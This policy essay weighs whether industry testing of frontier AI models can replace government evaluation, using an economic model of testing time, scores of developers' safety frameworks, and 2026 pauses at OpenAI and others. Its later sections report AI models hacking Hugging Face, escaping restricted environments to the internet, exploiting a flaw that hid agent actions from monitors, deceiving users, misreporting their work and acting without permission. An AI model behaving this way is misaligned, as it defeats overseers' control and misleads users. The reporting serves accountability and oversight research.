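# Government and industry evaluation of AI: incentives, access, accountability, and whether one can replace the other

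## Who tests advanced AI models, and the argument that industry cannot do it alone

An AI evaluation is a test of an AI model, its safeguards or its developer's practices, done to judge risk. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the developers that train and sell them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, evaluate their own. Outside companies and non-profits evaluate many of the same models, sometimes for a fee paid by the developer. Since 2023 governments have tested models as well. The UK does this through the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States through a Commerce Department centre now called CAISI. In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office has the power to run tests.

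Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister who founded AISI, said in 2023 that AI companies cannot "mark their own homework". The reasoning is that a company that earns money from a model has too little reason to look hard for harm to other people, so someone without that stake should look too. This argument leaves open which part of the testing needs an outsider, which outsider would do, and why it would have to be the state.

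### The three steps of an evaluation

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines who carries out audits in nine high-risk settings, mostly in the United States, including aircraft certification, cyber security at nuclear plants and the accounts of listed companies. It uses "audit" broadly to include evaluations, inspections and monitoring, and divides every audit into three steps: developing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence.

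Evaluating whether a model could help an untrained person make a chemical weapon takes three steps. First, someone decides which kinds of help would matter, writes the questions and sets a scoring rule. Second, someone puts the questions to the model, perhaps with its safeguards switched off, and records the answers. Third, someone decides whether the score means the model would really help a novice, and whether it is safe enough to release. It matters a good deal who makes these last decisions, because they can be lenient even when the test was honest.

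Industry and government can split the work of testing a model, with a private firm supplying the test and public officials doing the judging. In October 2026 the AI company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring method) for chemistry risks, through a partnership with CAISSI. The benchmark is meant to help government agencies determine how risky a model is, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

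An evaluator's ability to find problems also depends on how much of the model it can see. In black-box testing, the evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs, much as a customer would. In white-box testing, it also sees the model's internals, such as the numerical weights set by training and the computations that lead to an answer. Grey-box testing falls between the two. For example, the evaluator might see the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next word, but not the weights. The stage of training matters too, because a model that has not yet had its final tuning may do things that the finished product refuses to do. An evaluator who tests only the finished product may never learn of them.

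### Four kinds of evaluator

Evaluators differ in who picks them and who can dismiss them, and on that basis there are four kinds:

- The developer's own staff, whose work is internal evaluation. They know the model best and can test it while it is still in training.
- Outsiders whom the developer selects or pays. They bring a second pair of eyes, but the developer can choose somebody else next time.
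- Outsiders whom a public authority appoints. Stein and colleagues suggest a pool of audit firms, with each assignment going to a firm that has the right expertise. Independent verification organisations, which are private evaluators with a public licence or designation to check AI systems, would also belong here.
- Public bodies whose own employees run the tests.

A "private evaluator" is any company or non-profit outside the developer, whoever appoints or pays it. A "government evaluator" is a state body that tests models itself. Academics and civil-society groups also test models without being appointed by anyone. They often lack access to the most advanced systems, and Stein and colleagues advise evaluators without this access to develop their methods on open models and apply them to closed ones later.

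Public bodies and the firms they appoint are more independent of the developer, while private auditors tend to be quicker and more flexible. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies did more of the work themselves where the information was sensitive, where a company's claims were expensive to check, where experts understood the risk poorly, and where third parties could be seriously harmed. In aviation, public officials are heavily involved in all three steps. For radio-frequency devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only checks the auditors.

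All four conditions seem to hold for at least some tests of frontier models. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical model tests, especially grey-box and white-box ones. They suggest that a private market under public oversight may be more efficient for black-box tests and for audits of a company's governance and security. Their study describes who does the auditing in each industry and shows that governments habitually step in when outsiders are at risk. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether any of the nine regimes works, so the study does not show that government involvement makes outsiders safer.

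### AISI, CAISSI and the AI Office

The British government formed the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 from its Frontier AI Taskforce, which was then seven months old. In February 2025, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute to signal a focus on risks such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime.

In July 2026, the government announced in a fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, that it would divide the functions of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) among other departments and move responsibility for the AI Security Institute (AISI) to the Cabinet Office. AISI's home page still describes it as part of DSIT, as did the footer of a page it published on 30 November 2026, but this is out of date. Some accounts place AISI in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, a new structure that combines 10 Downing Street with the core Cabinet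 Office functions that serve the prime minister. This is probably because the fact sheet covers AISI's move under that office's heading, though it gives the Cabinet Office as the destination.

AISI cannot compel a developer to hand over a model. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's expertise for independent evaluation, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), but companies could decline.

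The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) has had three names in three years. The US government founded it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained of regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes an order by President Trump that the executive branch write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". CAISI took its current name in autumn 2026 because of that order.

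The centre has stayed at NIST throughout. Its mandate, on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also includes guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. In 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for tests before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). By November, it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

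The AI Office is a regulator that can also evaluate models. The European Commission created it in 2024, within its technology department, to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. It can demand information and impose penalties. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes the office's legal guarantee of access to models as a significant difference from its counterparts, some of which rely on companies to give access voluntarily.

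### What "substitute" means

Industry evaluation could replace public evaluation if governments could stop testing and society would still learn as much about the risks of AI and be able to do as much about them.

According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), AISI's directors wrote to Burnham in late November 2026 that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Burnham cited the letter before a parliamentary committee and called for an agreement among the G20 countries. Developers may well have known all of this already, and Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before. Even if the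 letter contained no new facts, it gave a head of government an assessment from people who do not sell models, and he used it, though that may not lead to anything.

Under this definition, a developer's tests could be technically better than the government's in every respect and still be no substitute, because the developer might keep the results to itself. But if a government evaluator learns nothing new, tells nobody and influences no decision, closing it would do society no harm, however poor the industry's own testing may be. Whether industry can replace public evaluation therefore depends on how well the public evaluators perform, as well as on the companies' shortcomings.

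"No loss" is also a demanding standard. Industry evaluation falls short of it if public testing adds even one useful thing, however small. Showing that public testing is worth paying for would take a further argument about costs.

### The argument in four premises

The case that industry cannot do the work alone concerns societal risk, which is possible harm to people who are neither the developer nor its customers. (Customers can find out for themselves whether a model writes good code.) It runs as follows:

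1. Part of the harm that an AI model can do falls on outsiders, so a developer's commercial interest undervalues preventing it.
2. That interest shapes what a developer tests, how long it tests, what it publishes and which results it acts on.
3. An evaluator whom the developer chooses or pays inherits part of the interest.
4. A government evaluator is free of the interest and can get the access, skill and standing that the work needs.

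Conclusion: industry evaluation cannot replace public evaluation of societal risk.

Premise 1 applies the economic idea of an externality, a cost that a decision imposes on people who have no part in it. Suppose a developer would bear a tenth of the cost of any accident, through lawsuits and lost sales, and outsiders would bear the rest. If the developer considers only its own finances, it will keep testing until one more dollar of testing saves it one dollar of expected loss. At that point, the extra dollar would still save society ten. More generally, a developer that bears a share *s* of the harm stops when another dollar of testing would prevent 1/*s* dollars of expected harm. The premise therefore weakens as *s* approaches one. Any share above zero gives the developer some reason to test, and the premise implies only that it will test too little, which could still be a lot of testing.

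Premise 2 is an inference from developers' motives to their conduct, and only evidence about their conduct can settle it. Premise 3 is needed because a developer might otherwise correct for its own bias by hiring someone else to check. Evidence from other industries supports this premise. Stein and colleagues cite earlier research in which private auditors with conflicts of interest failed to produce high-quality audits.

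Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue in *The Watchtower Imperative* that self-evaluation by developers is "structurally incapable of ensuring safety", for three reasons. First, companies design their evaluations to confirm that a product is ready for launch, and competition shortens the time for trying to break it. Second, internal red teams, the staff who attack a model to find its faults, are mostly adult technical professionals, and they do not think of the failures that a child or a confused elderly person would meet. Third, testing before release is occasional, while some harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, build up over months of use. As precedents, they cite aviation, medicines and financial auditing, where the law requires checks beyond the company's own.

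Only the first of these grounds concerns commercial interest. The other two would also count against a government evaluator. AISI recruits some of its senior technical staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so it may share the same blind spot, and a single test before release would miss slow harms even if a government ran it. The incentive ground also doesn't justify the word "incapable", because an interest in launching gives a company a reason to look less hard but doesn't prevent it from finding problems. More important, Williams and Scurrell call their remedy "institution-agnostic". They argue for external evaluation, which a sufficiently independent private body could provide. Their paper is therefore relevant to premises 1 and 2 but gives little support to premise 4.

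Yet the conclusion depends on premise 4, because the first three premises show only that industry testing leaves a gap, not that a government can fill it. If "can" means that a government could build a capable evaluator, given the right laws and enough money, the premise is fairly easy to believe, but it then supports a proposal for reform and is little evidence about existing evaluators. If it means that today's evaluators already have what they need, the premise is much harder to defend, because AISI and CAISSI both depend on developers' consent, and AISI lost access in 2026. CAISSI's duty to resist foreign regulation also suggests that an evaluator free of commercial interests can still have other interests.

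Secrecy also limits what industry can test alone. Some tests that bear on national security draw on secret information, and the article on the OECD's site points out that only government bodies with the right authorisation may be able to run them. Even a completely honest developer could not design a test around information it is legally barred from having. These tests cover a narrow set of risks, though they include some of the gravest. In the United States, much of this work would fall to agencies other than CAISI, whose own evaluations are unclassified.

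The opposing view is that companies know their models best and have their own reasons to keep them safe, so internal controls, combined with outside auditors and board oversight, are enough. The voluntary accord that several AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 takes this approach, with internal monitoring teams, independent assessments commissioned by the companies, and board committees that receive the results, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026).

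## What a developer gains and loses by testing its own models

Testing can save a developer money by preventing an expensive accident with its model. It also costs money, because the model earns nothing until its release, while rivals are selling theirs. A short calculation shows how many weeks of testing a company would choose if it considered only its own finances.

### How long to test

Suppose that a developer has finished a model and could release it today. Without further testing, the model has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe that costs *H* dollars. Testing turns up problems, the developer fixes them, and the probability shrinks by the same proportion each week. After *t* weeks it is p·e^(-kt), where *k* measures how fast testing works. Each week of delay costs the developer *c* dollars. As before, the developer bears a share *s* of the harm. The developer's expected cost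 is

c·t + s·p·e^(-kt)·H

The first term grows with every week of testing and the second shrinks. The developer should stop when one more week would cost exactly as much as it saves. Setting the derivative to zero gives c = k·p·s·H·e^(-kt), and therefore

t = (1/k)·ln(k·p·s·H/c)

If k·p·s·H is smaller than c, the logarithm is negative. Even the first week of testing then costs the developer more than it saves, so the best testing time is zero.

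This example uses p = 1%, H = $500 billion, k = 0.2 (so the risk falls by about 18% a week) and c = $100 million. The figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real model. With no testing, the expected harm is $5 billion.

| Share of the harm borne | Best testing time | Probability of catastrophe at release | Expected harm at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (society as a whole) | 11.5 weeks | 0.1% | $0.5 billion |
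| 50% | 8 weeks | 0.2% | $1 billion |
| 20% | 3.5 weeks | 0.5% | $2.5 billion |
| 10% or less | none | 1% | $5 billion |

Extending testing from 3.5 weeks to 11.5 would cost about $0.8 billion in delay and prevent $2 billion of expected harm, so it would be worthwhile for society. But a developer that bears 20% of the harm would pay the whole $0.8 billion and save itself only $0.4 billion.

As long as the developer tests at all, the gap between its choice and society's is (1/k)·ln(1/s), or about eight weeks in this example, and doesn't depend on *p* or *H*. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, the developer and society would each want another three and a half weeks of testing, and the gap would still be eight weeks. So a developer can sincerely spend longer testing its more dangerous models and still fall short of what society would want by the same amount.

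Competition raises *c*, the weekly cost of delay. If a race doubles it to $200 million, the developer with a 20% share stops testing altogether. But part of that cost is sales lost to a rival, which the rival gains. If those sales account for half of the $200 million, society still loses only $100 million a week, and the best testing period for society is still 11.5 weeks. Each early release also raises the cost of delay for other developers.

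The calculation leaves out a good deal, some of which favours developers. Customers lose the use of a better product while they wait, so a week's delay may cost society more than it costs the developer. If it cost society $500 million, society would also want only 3.5 weeks, the same as the developer with a 20% share. That is five times the developer's cost, which seems high for products that imitate existing ones and even for most improved ones, since customers can use the previous model or a rival's in the meantime, but nobody has measured it. People at AI companies may also care about strangers for reasons other than money.

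The formula also leaves out other problems. It treats *p* as known, although finding out *p* is a major reason to test. It assumes that the developer fixes what it finds. It also measures time from when the model is finished, but models can do damage before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation.

### Customers, insurers and courts

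Someone who trusts developers to test their own models can accept the formula but dispute the value of *s*. The share covers every loss the company suffers from an accident, including lost customers, higher insurance premiums and staff who leave. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) put the valuation in OpenAI's planned funding round at $1.25 trillion, two and a half times the *H* of the example. The owners of such a company could lose a great deal in a catastrophe even if no victim won a lawsuit. An offensive answer from a chatbot may do the public very little damage but bring the company weeks of bad publicity. For small harms like this, the share can exceed one, in which case Premise 1 fails.

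A developer tends to bear a smaller share of the very large harms that matter most to outsiders, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. A developer worth $50 billion would bear at most a tenth of a $500 billion catastrophe, and at that share the formula gives no testing at all.

Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) argues that rushing untrustworthy models to market scares buyers away, though it warns that companies in a rush can neglect to protect against real risks. Its example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose R1 model was found by the security firm Enkrypt AI to be more likely than comparable American models to produce malicious code and content related to chemical and biological risks. Businesses could take precautions once they knew this, but they learned it from an outside firm.

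Insurers could charge developers more for careless testing before any accident happens, but only if they cover the risk. An insurer that has excluded a risk has no reason to ask how well a developer tests for it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) urge governments to settle insurers' requests about excluding AI risks from their policies, and to require explicit cover from frontier developers that sell to government.

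Courts need to trace a harm to a product, but Williams and Scurrell observe that harms to users' development appear slowly and are hard to attribute, so companies put off dealing with them. Fines can also be small. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own safety framework, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. In the example above, one week's delay costs a hundred times that amount.

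Reputation may be the most promising of these forces because it requires neither a lawsuit nor a policy, though it can only reflect what people find out. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators.

### When silence counts against a firm

One argument from economics is that people will learn a firm's results even if no law requires the firm to disclose them. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed, in separate papers, why firms with good, verifiable results will disclose them, and why buyers will then assume the worst of a firm that says nothing.

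In a hypothetical market, ten developers have models with safety scores from 1 to 10, one at each score. Each developer knows its own score and can publish it or keep quiet, but cannot publish a false one. Buyers pay more for safer models and know that every developer has a score. If all ten keep quiet, buyers assume the average, 5.5, so the developer with a 10 does better by publishing. The average of the other nine is then 5, so the developer with a 9 publishes too, and the same reasoning applies to each developer down to the one with a 2. The developer with a 1 gains nothing by publishing, but buyers can infer its score because it is the only one that hasn't published.

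If AI testing worked like this, the part of premise 2 about publication would be wrong. Commercial interest would push results into the open.

The argument holds only if buyers can verify the results, and Brundage and colleagues give reasons to doubt that they can. Public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether the developer softened or withheld bad findings. If buyers cannot tell a strict test from a lenient one, a developer with a weak result can publish something that looks strong. Buyers then have little reason to trust published results, or to think worse of a developer that publishes none. In facial recognition, by contrast, buyers can compare brands on the same test. Since 2017, according to Brookings, NIST has tested algorithms that developers submit voluntarily and ranked them by accuracy.

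The argument also holds only if buyers care about the result. A law firm choosing a model to review contracts will pay for accuracy and confidentiality, but it has almost no commercial reason to pay more for a model that refuses to help a stranger attack a hospital's computers. A developer can say nothing about whether its model refuses such requests and charge the law firm the same price. Even perfect verification would not help here, because the people with the most reason to read the results are not the buyers.

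Finally, buyers have to know that a result exists. If a developer publishes no result, buyers can't tell whether it never ran the test or ran it and disliked the answer, so a developer that fears a bad result has a reason not to test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI's safety report on its o3-mini model said that an older model, GPT-4o, could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning (extra training on specialised material), but gave no such results for newer models. Readers could not tell whether OpenAI had bad results for those models or no results at all.

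### Shorter tests at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days (relayed in Chivers 2025, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*). Testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023 but now sometimes had less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The Financial Times report drew on eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) attributes the cuts to OpenAI's wish to keep its competitive edge, including over developers such as DeepSeek that let anyone download their models. The formula predicts such cuts when *c* goes up.

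The Decoder reports that Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, defended the change by pointing to automated testing and said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. He could be right, because time is a poor measure of thoroughness. Suppose automation made testing ten times as fast, so that *k* rose from 0.2 to 2. The developer with a 20% share would then test for a week and a half, less than half as long as before, but would release a model with a tenth as much risk as before.

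It is unclear whether automation had improved testing that much. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 before its release, according to The Decoder. That is longer than "days", which suggests that the reported cut did not apply to every tester. METR still called the time relatively short. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR had used only simple software to let the model act and expected more effort to bring out better performance. The test was therefore not thorough, since METR itself expected to have underestimated the model.

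The Decoder reports that a former technical employee also criticized OpenAI for testing "checkpoints", or intermediate versions of a model, and then continuing to develop the model. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. An outsider cannot verify this without access to both.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines levels of dangerous capability. If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the associated risks before releasing it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The executives who decide are therefore also responsible for the cost of delay.

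### What the frameworks promise

Twelve developers had published frameworks of this kind by December 2025. That month, Stelling and colleagues, then all at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria they had adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave supporting quotations and reasons for each score. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

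Low scores could simply mean that the criteria were impossible to meet. To test this, Stelling and colleagues calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a developer would get if it matched the best of the twelve developers on every criterion. It was 54%, three times the median score.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
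| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, where developers could improve by following precedents from other industries, without a scientific breakthrough. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept, and many used noncommittal phrases like "may consider" for important actions such as pausing development. Several measured risk against what competitors were doing, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments.

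The scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less than it promises. They also record whether a commitment is present rather than how good it is, and the scoring involves judgement. The benchmark comes from an earlier paper whose lead author also took part in the scoring. Still, the finding relevant to premise 2 is that the commitments are often too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company has kept them, and this does not depend on whether Anthropic deserved 34% or 44%.

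Two months later, Anthropic, the developer with the highest score, withdrew one of its firmest promises, which was to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy included this pledge, but version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped it. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new version relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

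In the formula, a company with a long lead has a low *c* and loses little by waiting. The new policy keeps the pause only for that case. The change can still be defended, because if a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model anyway, one company's pause may do little for the public and may let a less careful developer take the lead. But this is an argument for rules that bind every developer at once. It also implies that a company under competitive pressure cannot be relied on to stop by itself, which is close to premise 2, on acting on results.

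### The pauses of 2026

And yet developers did stop, several times, later the same year.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that, based on its own evaluations, it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cyber-attacks. OpenAI describes that level as the ability to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. The company said it would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

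Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a broader slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. The new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays", and monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. The statement acknowledged that OpenAI's earlier monitoring had not covered all the runs in which models used tools, a gap the company was now paying to close.

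In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and OpenAI made repairs before resuming training. In an earlier pilot review, two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the groups that it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, as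 The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

OpenAI also gave up a product, confirming on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model deceived its users more than its predecessor had, sometimes failing to report accurately what it had or had not done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that safety always involves a trade-off and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual conference for software developers.

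Bloomberg reports that a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. The decision delayed OpenAI by between two and a half and seven weeks, depending on when in October it had meant to release the earlier model. A company that treated testing as a formality would not have accepted such a delay in a close race.

Other developers have also paused or delayed work. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training tasks for several weeks and halted external cyber evaluations, according to its own post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A company may therefore pause even if it hasn't pledged to. Meta delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg mentioned the delay while suggesting that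 the industry did not need a general slowdown, so he had a reason to publicize it.

### How far outside pressure explains the restraint

Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research, explained the company's August measures by telling reporters that everything it was doing was meant to prevent another incident like the one involving Hugging Face, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*. The September pause also followed an escape. Anthropic had also reported that test versions of its models had got into other organisations' systems.

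An incident can change a developer's behaviour in two ways. The company may learn that its models are more dangerous than it thought, which raises its estimate of *p*. The incident can also draw attention from journalists, customers and politicians, so that the next accident would harm the company more, which raises *s*. Under the formula, either change leads to longer testing, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which one is responsible. The distinction matters because public attention may fade, whereas what the company learns about danger should last.

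The announcement of 7 August is the best evidence that a developer can restrain itself. OpenAI found the problem in its own tests and applied a rule it had already written, and it says that Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack. But that attack had happened only weeks earlier. Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* calls the slowdown one of the first times that a developer had publicly held back a model's development over security, and places it after a series of incidents in which developers lost control of their models. Earlier models may have given developers less reason to stop. A costly pause in a year without such incidents, over a danger that customers did not care about, would be stronger evidence of self-restraint than anything that happened in 2026.

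Developers also said that competition made restraint harder. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that when OpenAI paused training in August, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for more coordination across the industry. Reuters reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in September, and that Altman and Elon Musk agreed. If every developer slows down together, none loses sales to the others, so *c* falls for all of them. The leading companies would also benefit from a slowdown that kept challengers behind them, so their requests are partly self-interested. Even so, the requests suggest that delay costs them something.

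OpenAI's own tests prompted it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, so this decision owes least to any particular incident. But it came after months of scrutiny, when a misbehaving product would have been unusually embarrassing. The public also learned little about the tests. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the Journal did not identify. OpenAI stopped the release largely over faults that a paying customer would notice, since the model exceeded its instructions and misreported its work. Such faults can hurt outsiders too, but a developer has a strong commercial reason to find them. The decision is much weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that served its customers perfectly and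 was dangerous only to other people.

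## Which risks developers and governments choose to test

If commercial interest shapes what developers test, as premise 2 holds, we would expect them to test more for harms that would cost them money than for harms that wouldn't. We can work out roughly which harms are which before looking at the testing record.

### Who suffers, and whom they can blame

How much a harm would cost a developer depends mostly on whether it falls on customers or outsiders, and whether anyone could trace it to that developer. Customers who are harmed can switch to a competitor, but outsiders have to complain or sue, which is hard if they don't know whose model was responsible.

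| Harm | Who mostly suffers | Traceable to one developer? | Testing by a purely commercial developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An embarrassing output | The developer and its customers | Yes, a screenshot is enough | Heavy |
| A leak of customer data | Customers | Usually | Heavy |
| Help with a biological weapon | Outsiders | Sometimes | Some, but too little |
| Mass persuasion | Mostly outsiders | Rarely | Very little |
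| Job loss across an economy | Outsiders | No | None |

Police would investigate a biological attack, and records of the attacker's conversations might lead them to the model used. They would find much less if the attacker had run a downloaded model on a private computer. Persuasion works through many small shifts of opinion, and a voter who changes her mind may not know that she was talking to a machine. If a clerk loses his job because employers across his industry have bought AI tools, he has no single developer to blame.

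In the formula for testing time, poor traceability lowers *s*, the developer's share of the harm. Suppose a developer would pay half the cost of a harm if outsiders traced it to that developer, which they could do one time in ten. Its share is then 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%. When many developers contribute to the same harm, each developer's testing also prevents less of it. If one of ten similar developers made its model completely safe, it would remove about a tenth of the harm, and less if users moved to the other nine.

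A model's ability to persuade people or replace workers may benefit the developer's customers while harming others. An advertiser will pay more for a persuasive model, and an employer who wants to cut wage costs will pay more for one that can replace staff. A purely commercial developer might measure both abilities carefully, as selling points, without examining their effects on voters or displaced workers.

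### What developers publish

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, interviewed 16 experts from developers, evaluation companies, universities and civil society between January and April 2024. Its report *Under the radar?* (2024) concluded that evaluations at the time seemed to serve corporate needs or academic curiosity rather than the public or regulators. Its blog post about the same research, *Safety first?* (2024), added that commercial incentives led large companies to favour tests of performance and of problems that could damage their reputations.

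This fits the prediction, but the evidence is limited. The blog post attributes the complaint about company interests to "many evaluators", but the full report's notes link it to a single independent evaluator. Testing has also changed a lot since early 2024.

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, scored 186 reports that developers had issued with their models and 248 sources published after release, most of them by outsiders. The scores measured how much detail each gave on seven subjects, including bias, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data and screen content. A report scored 0 on a subject it left out, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation, and 3 for results with enough detail to interpret. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

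That gap probably exaggerates the difference. Reuel and colleagues found the outside studies largely by searching for the seven subjects, so a paper on bias had plenty of detail about bias. They included developers' reports regardless of what the reports covered.

Developers reported most consistently on sensitive content, such as hate speech. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from developers, one of whom said that companies worry about their reputations and therefore concentrate on toxic outputs more than on bias. Only 8% of developers' reports covered data and moderation labour. Environmental reporting fell from an average of 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. Each average covers only a few models, but developers had clearly known how to report environmental impacts, so a lack of methods can't explain the decline. One interviewee said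 that the environment had become a touchy subject and companies did not want to look bad. Another said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

Privacy fits the prediction less well. Developers also scored poorly on it, even though a leak of customer data should worry any company. This may be partly because the category includes personal information that a model has memorised from its training data, which may concern people who were never customers. Reuel and colleagues also blame a lack of reliable methods.

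Removing the profit motive does not guarantee better reporting either. Academic and non-profit developers scored higher than industry on reporting environmental costs, as predicted, but government organisations that had built models had the lowest overall average of any sector, 0.36 against 0.56 for industry.

All these scores measure what developers published, and developers may have run some of the missing tests without publishing the results. The scores also exclude effects on whole societies, such as job losses, which depend on how people use a model.

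### Why developers test for weapons and cyber-attacks

Reuel and colleagues also left out biosecurity, a risk that does not fit the simple prediction that developers test less for harms to outsiders. Most victims of a biological attack would be outsiders, as would many victims of a cyber-attack, yet developers put a great deal of work into testing whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer system. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra because of its own cyber tests.

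Developers may test heavily for catastrophes because even a small share of an enormous loss is a large sum. A developer that had to cover a tenth of a $500 billion catastrophe would lose $50 billion, fifty times what it would lose from a $1 billion data leak that it paid for in full. Commercial interest alone can therefore produce a lot of testing, so the amount of testing doesn't show whether developers stop too early.

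Fear of regulation is another possible reason. *Under the radar?* says that several leading developers tie their tests to release decisions in response to voluntary frameworks from the British and American governments. Illinois has since gone further and will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits of catastrophic risk from 2028, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). If such pressure explains much of the testing, some of industry's best work depends on governments' interest and might shrink if they lost it.

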